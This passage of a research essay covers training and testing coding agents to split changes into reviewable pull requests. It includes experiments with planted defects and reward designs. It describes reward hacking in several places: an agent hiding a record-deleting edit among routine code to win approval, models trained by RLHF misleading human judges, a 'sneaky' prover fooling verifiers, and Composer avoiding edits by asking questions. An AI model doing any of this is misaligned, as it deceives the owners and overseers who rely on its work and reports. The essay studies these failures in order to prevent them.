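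4. A random draw decides whether each reviewer gets the pieces or the undivided work.
5. Reviewers report the defects they find and say what they would accept.

The researchers should choose the defects before they see the division, so that they can't favour either version. In the shop, they could plant a payment amount in the wrong unit, which is visible in one line, and a refund calculation that rounds differently from the charges, which a reviewer can find only by comparing two parts. They could also leave in the deletion of records, which works as written but goes against the owner's instructions. Reviewers should find the refund defect less often if the agent separates code that belongs together, and the test must be able to detect that difference.

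Both groups need the same explanations. If only the smaller pull requests had descriptions, the test would partly measure the benefit of descriptions. The undivided pull request's description should therefore include the text of all the smaller ones' descriptions.

The order of the files has to match too. Rahman and colleagues found that files listed later in a pull request were more likely to contain bugs that the review had missed. If dividing the work moved the refund code from the end of a long list to the top of a short one, reviewers might find more defects there just because they reached it before they got tired. The agent could have achieved that benefit by reordering the files, without dividing the work.

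| What to record | How | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | Divide the planted defects a reviewer reports by the number planted | This is the main result |
| False alarms | Have judges who don't know the reviewer's group check every other report | Someone who objects to everything will "find" every defect |
| Time | Measure from opening the work to the last decision, without a limit | A higher detection rate may only reflect longer reading |
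| Understanding | Ask what the new code does in a particular case | A reviewer can spot a defect without knowing what the change is for |

The judges are needed because the agent's code may contain real defects that nobody planted. For the shop, a good question to test understanding would be how much tax a customer gets back if she returns three items one at a time. It has a definite answer that reviewers can't work out from the pull request titles.

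Another group could get the same number of pieces, cut at arbitrary points. If these reviewers did as well as those with the agent's pieces, the benefit would come from having less to read at once, not from where the agent chose to cut.

### How many reviewers it needs

In one group of Baum and colleagues' reviewers, 36 per cent found a particular pair of swapped arguments in the large change, and 76 per cent found a similar swap in the small one. Suppose that dividing a large change raises the detection rate for such a defect from 36 to 60 per cent, a little over half of that gap. The number of reviewers needed in each group is:

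```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 x (0.36 x 0.64 + 0.60 x 0.40) / (0.60 - 0.36)^2
  = 7.84 x 0.4704 / 0.0576
  = 64
```

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, which means a four in five chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The middle term reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the rise. The experiment therefore needs about 128 people in total.

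Because the formula divides by the square of the rise, detecting a smaller rise takes far more reviewers. Detecting a rise from 36 to 48 per cent would take about 260 in each group. By the same formula, an experiment with 14 in each group, like the one by di Biase and colleagues, would have good odds of detecting a rise from 36 per cent only if it reached about 82 per cent.

Planting more defects reduces the number of reviewers needed, but not proportionally, because a reviewer who finds one defect is more likely to find another. If each reviewer looks for six defects and the results for any two have a correlation of 0.2, the six results provide as much information as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3 independent observations. About 22 reviewers in each group would then be enough to detect the same rise in the average detection rate.

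The reviewers would still all be reviewing the same change, and the agent may have divided that one well. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran into a similar problem when testing AI code review on eight cases with planted defects. An apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis accounted for the fact that findings from the same case tend to be similar. Kwon concludes that the design was too small to show an effect, so the result does not rule one out.

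If each change counts as one result, the test needs at least six changes to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, and with only six the division would have to help in all of them. Five results would all go the same way by chance 6.25 per cent of the time, and six would 3.1 per cent of the time. The division won't help every time, so a dozen or more changes would be sensible. Each person could review several of them, some divided and some whole, as long as nobody sees the same change twice.

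### AI reviewers as stand-ins

Few companies would recruit 128 developers every time they changed their agent. They could run the same test overnight with AI reviewers, but the results would be useful only if dividing the work helped AI reviewers in the same cases as it helps people. This is doubtful. People may miss defects in a large change because they can't keep it all in mind or they stop trying, whereas an AI model can take in all 1,400 lines at once and doesn't give up partway through.

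AI reviewers may also look in places that people don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several noted that an AI reviewer had gone through a paper's code, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened it. In the shop, an AI reviewer might open the refund code however the agent had divided the work, and so find the extra cent even if the division would mislead most people.

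The choice of defects matters even more with AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models searched five short functions, each with one planted bug. Some of the bugs counted as mistakes only by the conventions of a particular industry. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. If a model always finds a defect, or never does, dividing the work can't change its detection rate, so the test would show no effect however much the division helped human reviewers.

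Running one model 64 times is closer to asking one person 64 times than to asking 64 reviewers, because the runs share the same blind spots. Using several models from different companies helps, but there are only a few of those.

AI reviewers are still useful for preparing the experiment. They can show which planted defects are too obvious, and they can compare ten ways of dividing a change so that people need to try only the two most promising. To find out whether AI reviewers can replace people, researchers could give both groups the same dozen changes and check whether dividing the work helped both groups on the same changes. Until somebody does this, a higher detection rate among AI reviewers is evidence only about AI review. That limit matters even more if a developer wants to use AI reviewers' results as a reward in training.

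### Testing work other than code

The same experiment would work for the shop's 400 emails to suppliers. Researchers would plant four errors, including a wrong amount and a promise to pay a supplier the shop is in a dispute with. Half of the reviewers would get a single list of the 400 emails, and the other half would get the same emails sorted by the agent into 13 decisions. All reviewers could open any email. A false alarm would be a correct email that a reviewer holds back. To test understanding, researchers could ask reviewers which suppliers won't get the full amount this month.

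The final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is a good model. Twelve people each used both the ordinary display and the new one to check answers that an agent had found on the web. With each display they judged four answers, two of them wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 50 per cent. They were right 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary display and 77 per cent with the new one. With so few people, the new display could plausibly have made them moderately less accurate or much more accurate.

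The false confidence that came with the new display was easier to see. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Thirteen neatly sorted decisions could give the shop's owner the same false confidence, so a test of divided work should record confidence as well.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Likewise, someone who checked all 400 emails against the accounts would find the wrong amount however the agent had presented the emails. The test therefore needs either a time limit or too much work for anyone to redo.

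Errors are also harder to define outside code. In the team's first study, people asked an agent how much they would save with an annual pass to an aquarium whose daily prices varied. Those who noticed the variation disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest or the weekend one. Planted errors should therefore contradict something definite, such as an invoice or a written instruction. Reviewers should also be able to answer that they don't have enough information. The researchers came to accept that answer as correct on several tasks in their second study.

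All these tests start from the requests an agent has sent, but an agent can also fail by not asking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark called FeedbackTrace, which uses real sessions where a user objected to something an agent did, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The benchmark hides the objection and tests whether a monitoring program can pick out the decision that the agent should have asked the user to confirm. Researchers could use the same sessions to test whether an agent stops to ask before it makes that decision. But the benchmark covers only decisions that a user noticed and complained about. It would probably never include a refund that is one cent too high, so researchers would have to plant such cases themselves.

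## How the behaviour could be trained

A test that separates good divisions from bad ones can also supply the reward for training an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and a program or a person gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make what it did in the better attempts more likely. In one common method, the better attempts are those that score above the average of their group. Suppose the shop's agent divides its 1,400 lines in four ways, which score 5, 23, 6 and 14. The average is 12, so training makes the divisions that scored 23 and 14 more likely and the other two less likely. The model isn't told why one division scored higher than another, so it learns whatever raises the score, including tricks its developers never thought of, which researchers call reward hacking.

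A developer could choose among at least six rewards, and an agent could exploit all of them to some extent.

| Reward | What it would teach the agent | How the agent could earn it without helping the owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner's approval | To send work that she accepts | Put doubtful edits among routine ones |
| A size limit | To keep every pull request short | Cut related code apart |
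| Agreement with developers' divisions | To divide work as developers did | Copy their careless divisions too |
| Runnable steps | To keep the shop working after each step | Send everything in one step |
| Planted defects that AI reviewers find | To make mistakes visible to AI models | Write in a way that helps AI models but not people |
| Planted defects that people find | To make mistakes visible to people | Make only the planted kinds of defect easy to find |

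### Rewarding approval

Approval is the easiest reward to collect, because owners give it anyway, but it rewards work for looking right. Suppose the owner would approve the new provider's code 95 per cent of the time and the deletion of customer records 10 per cent of the time. If the agent sends them separately, its average approval rate is 52.5 per cent. If it puts the 30 lines that delete records among the provider code, under the title "Remove leftovers of the old provider", she might approve the combined pull request 90 per cent of the time. Even if the agent has no intention to deceive her, some of its attempts will happen to mix the two, and training on approval will make those attempts more common.

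Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward comes from people's judgements or from a substitute that is easier to obtain. For programming tasks, the substitute was whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write only a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. The share they approved was about 14 percentage points higher for programs written after the model's training, although the share that was correct had barely risen. On tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones. The later programs had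 fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so the students relied on their own small tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults, mostly in its other half, where a model answered questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was not given the stories, so there was almost nothing to learn except how to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared.

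Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or the training on programs. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming tasks, and its limit on answer length may by itself have favoured dense code. The figures for programs are therefore doubtful, but nobody has refuted them. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that products trained on user reactions have already shown it.

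*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case closer to the shop's. The coding company Cursor trains its model, Composer, on what users do after each response, and produces a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but this reward set no limit on it. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

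A better reward would depend on whether the owner's decision was right. The agent would get the same reward when she refused a harmful pull request as when she accepted a sound one, so it would have no reason to hide the deletion. But the training software needs labels showing which pull requests are harmful, and these usually don't exist unless somebody planted the harm.

### Rewarding small changes

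An agent rewarded for keeping every pull request under 200 lines would split the 390 lines of provider code wherever it reached the limit, even between parts that the owner has to read together. It could also stay under the limit by leaving out tests or squeezing several steps into one unreadable line. If the reward kept rising as pull requests got shorter, the agent would earn the most reward by dividing the shop's change into 1,400 one-line pull requests. Jackson and colleagues mention a similar trick, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to score better on simplicity.

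Rewarding the agent for making the whole change smaller works better, because cutting the change into pieces doesn't reduce the total. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short Python functions and measured how much more code each model changed than it had to. For one bug that needed only a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Three experienced developers then compared pairs of working repairs. In 94.8 per cent of the pairs they could decide, the majority found the repair with less unnecessary change easier to review. The developers judged only ease of review and did not look for defects.

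Zhu and colleagues then trained a model to make smaller repairs. Training it to imitate good examples worked poorly on kinds of bug that the examples didn't include. Reinforcement learning worked better on unfamiliar kinds of bug, where the model's repairs passed the tests 78 per cent of the time with few unnecessary edits. Its general coding ability did not decline. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train an agent to divide its work, since no set of examples can cover every project.

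A reward for small changes should exclude changes that are small because they are incomplete. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) multiplied a score for small edits by a score for code that builds and passes its tests, so a tiny edit that broke the program scored zero. Adding the two scores would still have given that edit some reward. The training halved the size of one model's edits, and its edits to code written by each of the four other models passed more tests.

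The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether training is necessary. Asking models to preserve as much of the existing code as possible reduced unnecessary edits in all 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, but a similar request did not reliably help the five models in the *CROCODIL* study, most of which were small. Both studies dealt with edits to single functions, so an agent with this training might send the shop's owner fewer lines but would not have learned where to divide them.

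### Copying developers and keeping the program running

A developer who wants to train that skill directly could reward the agent for dividing work the way people did. A program can calculate the score that Lin and colleagues use instantly, and a company could easily collect more tasks like theirs from public project histories. The agent would probably learn some useful habits, such as keeping a test with the code it checks. But it would also learn to combine unrelated edits that a programmer happened to make on the same afternoon.

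A less rigid version rewards work that looks like a person's. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a second model learns to tell human solutions from those of the model being trained. The reward for a solution is the probability the second model gives that a human wrote it, multiplied by a score for correctness. The second model keeps learning during the training, so a trick that fools it once may not work for long. On a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, this method raised the share of truly correct answers from 20 to 60 per cent, while a model trained on the checker alone learned to exploit the fault. But looking human is only useful if the people whose work the agent imitates divided it well, and the developer who posted 500 separate patches to one Linux file did not.

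Requiring every step to run is more useful than rewarding it, because a single commit with all 1,400 lines would earn the full reward. The training software can instead give a score of zero to any division that leaves the shop unable to start after any step, and use another reward to choose among the rest. The agent then gains nothing by sending a single large commit.

### Training models to produce checkable work

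Researchers have already trained models to produce work that others can check, though mostly in mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used primary-school arithmetic problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible even though the answers were right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the judges made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

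To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues had two models play a game over several rounds:

1. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, some of them wrong.
2. A much weaker model, the verifier, learns to predict which solutions are correct. It typically had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.
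4. In the next round, a new verifier also learns from these solutions, so the old tricks stop working.

Each solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, −1 and −4, which average 0. In the helpful role, the solution with 3 earns 3 if it is correct, and the one with 2 loses 2 if it is wrong. The two below the average lose 1 each, whether or not they are correct. The prover therefore earns a positive reward in this role only when its solution is both correct and convincing. In the sneaky role, the correct solution with 3 would lose 3 and the wrong one with 2 would earn 2.

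By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model before training, and the prover solved many more problems. But OpenAI says the game achieved only half of the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone. On the researchers' arithmetic test, the prover got about 60 per cent correct instead of 80, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The game also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it only on easy ones.

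They also tried rewarding the prover just for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. The verifiers became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human test was a flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an AI reviewer's approval would be no better as a reward than the owner's. The verifier's ability also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and people found the solutions hard to follow when the two had equal computing power. An AI reviewer as capable as the shop's agent might likewise easily follow a division of work that would confuse the owner.

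Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a weak verifier can check them, without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals and 22.3 per cent for a model trained on their version of the older game. They suggest that the older game may have done badly partly because its model had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. For the shop, the same separation would mean finishing the code first and then learning how to present it.

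In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have a model write each solution together with a weaker one, and a coin toss after every word decides which continues. Both share the result, so the stronger model has to write in a way that the weaker one can continue. When the two later took turns by whole steps, the stronger model kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score, compared with 94.3 per cent after ordinary training, and it was no worse by itself. Jiao and colleagues chose to switch after words because a model could avoid switches between sentences by never ending a sentence. Similarly, an agent that decides where its pull requests end can learn to finish fewer pull requests if every review risks lowering its reward.

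A developer can also reward honest descriptions. The training prompts in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) include something that may sway the model towards a particular answer. An AI judge sees only the model's answer and decides whether it matches that one. In a separate call, the judge sees only the reasoning and decides whether the model openly named the influence. The model gets 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is.

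In the shop, one judge could check the code for deleted data while another checked the description for any mention of a deletion. The agent would then lose 2 for not mentioning a deletion or for mentioning one it hadn't made. But the developer would have to change the 4 to 0, because otherwise the agent would earn more by deleting data and saying so than by leaving the data alone.

### Learning where to divide

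The idea of dividing work so that people can judge it is older than coding agents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person train an AI system on questions too hard to answer directly, by breaking them into easier ones. In *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues divided books into short sections by a fixed rule, then had a model summarise the sections and summarise those summaries, so that a person could judge each step without reading the whole book.

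The closest precedent for learning how to divide the work is *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They took 30 difficult problems for which GPT-4 had written faulty programs, and had a model rewrite each program as smaller functions with the same behaviour. Programmers then tried to repair the programs.

| | Repaired without division | Repaired with the learned division |
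| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Other programmers | 30.0% | 63.3% |

The other programmers also worked faster, taking 12 minutes instead of 40 to get 68 per cent of the tests to pass.

Wen and colleagues measured how much a division helps by adding up the share of tests that pass at each moment while a person works. Suppose 40 per cent of a program's tests pass at the start and the person has an hour. If she gets them all to pass after 10 minutes, the total is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If she needs 40 minutes, it is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36. A division therefore scores well if it helps her make progress early, even if she would have finished without it.

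They also asked people to guess which of two divisions would help more, without trying to repair either. The guesses were right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1 per cent of the time after seeing a few examples of divisions that had helped or hindered people, along with the reasons those people gave. When training an agent, it is therefore safer to measure how well reviewers do with each division than to ask which they prefer.

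The study shows that a model can learn to divide work in a way that helps people repair faulty programs. Every program was wrong, so the study does not show whether this also helps people find out if anything is wrong. Wen and colleagues also did not test subtle errors that people tend to overlook. They taught the model through examples in its instructions and left reinforcement learning for later work.

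### A possible procedure for the payment change

No AI company appears to have published an account of training an agent to divide its work for a reviewer. The nearest statement comes from OpenAI (2025), which trained codex-1, the model behind its first cloud-based coding agent, by reinforcement learning to match "human style and PR preferences". That might include how people divide pull requests, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Others provide tools instead. GitHub's *Get started with stacked pull requests* describes a feature that lets people and agents break a large change into a chain of small pull requests, each building on the one before. The following procedure is therefore a proposal, which nobody has tested:

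1. The agent finishes the whole change, and a program runs the shop's tests.
2. The agent proposes several divisions of the finished code and writes a description for every pull request. A program rejects any division that loses a line or leaves the shop unable to start.
3. The trainers plant the same defects in the same lines of every division.
4. AI reviewers read each division, one pull request at a time, and report what they find.
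5. A program scores each division on the defects found, the false alarms and the reviewers' time.
6. Training makes the divisions with above-average scores more likely.
7. People who took no part in the training review changes that played no part in it either.

The score in step 5 could be:

```
score = 10 x defects found - 3 x false alarms - 0.2 x minutes
```

With six planted defects and invented results, the four divisions from the beginning of this section could have earned their scores as follows:

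| Division of the 1,400 lines | Defects found | False alarms | Minutes | Score | Compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pull request | 2 | 1 | 60 | 5 | −7 |
| Four, divided by purpose | 4 | 1 | 70 | 23 | +11 |
| Fourteen of equal length | 3 | 2 | 90 | 6 | −6 |
| Three, with the rounding inside the provider code | 3 | 1 | 65 | 14 | +2 |

Which division scores highest depends heavily on how many points the trainers deduct for each minute of review. At 0.2 points a minute, the division by purpose scores highest by a wide margin. Above 2 points a minute, the single pull request would score highest because reviewers get through it fastest, and the agent would learn to send work that people skim. The trainers should also give more points for catching serious defects, because missing the deletion of customer records is much worse than missing a misspelled label.

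The trainers plant the defects after the agent has divided the code, so that it can't isolate each one in its own pull request. Since the agent doesn't know where the defects will be, it has to divide the code in a way that would expose a mistake anywhere. A disadvantage is that its descriptions then refer to the code as it was before the trainers planted the defects. If a description says that refunds round like charges, a reviewer can find a planted rounding defect by comparing the description with the code. An agent that had made the mistake itself might have described the faulty rounding as intended. Some of the training should therefore use real mistakes that agents have made, with the descriptions they wrote at the time.

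AI reviewers can keep all 1,400 lines in view, so they need limits like a person's. The trainers could let them carry only a short note from one pull request to the next, which roughly imitates an owner who reads the pull requests on different days. The trainers could also use reviewer models of several sizes, since the verifiers in the prover-verifier game worked best when they were weaker than the prover but not too weak.

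Even then, the agent may learn something that helps only AI reviewers, such as a phrase in the description that makes them read more carefully. People have to check for this in step 7, using the experiment with planted defects from the previous section to compare the agent before and after training. The defects should include kinds that the training never used. If AI reviewers find far more planted defects after the training but people don't find more, the reward has failed.

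The trainers could also pay people to provide the reward directly. Reviewing four divisions of each of 1,000 changes, at an hour per division, would take 4,000 hours. At the 30 dollars an hour that Wen and colleagues paid their programmers, the reviews would cost 120,000 dollars. A large AI company could afford that, but it would need new reviews whenever the agent started dividing its work differently. It could instead have people review a few hundred divisions and train a model to predict which ones help reviewers. The agent may in time learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so people would still have to test the result.

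### Planning the work in parts

This procedure teaches an agent to divide work it has already finished. That is easier to train than planning work in parts, because all the divisions contain the same code and any difference in score comes from how the agent presented it. The training also can't make the code worse. But by the time the work is finished, the agent may have built 390 lines of provider code on a way of rounding that the owner will refuse. An agent that plans its work in parts can ask her about the rounding before it writes that code.

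Planning is harder to reward because four attempts at the shop's change would produce four different programs, and one may score better just because it has fewer bugs. Writing code in parts from the start may also make it slightly worse. When Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write programs already divided into functions, it solved 16.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 18.3 per cent when it wrote in its usual way. The gap is two problems in 120, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4 is an old model. But a developer who trains an agent to plan in parts should check that its code still works as well as before.

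It would make sense to train division first and planning afterwards, with a reward that covers the whole job. The reward would depend on whether the shop works at the end, how much of the owner's time the agent used, and how much code it had to throw away. Asking a question should carry a penalty, or the agent may learn to ask instead of act, as Composer did. The penalty for unapproved harm should be much larger, or the agent may learn never to ask.

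For most of this training, another AI model could play the owner. It would know things the agent doesn't, for example that the tax office may want the old customer records, and would mention them only if the agent raised the subject. The agent would earn its reward by bringing up the deletion before running the script. In some tasks, the owner should say she wants everything in one pull request, so that the agent also learns to follow an instruction that overrides its habit of dividing the work.
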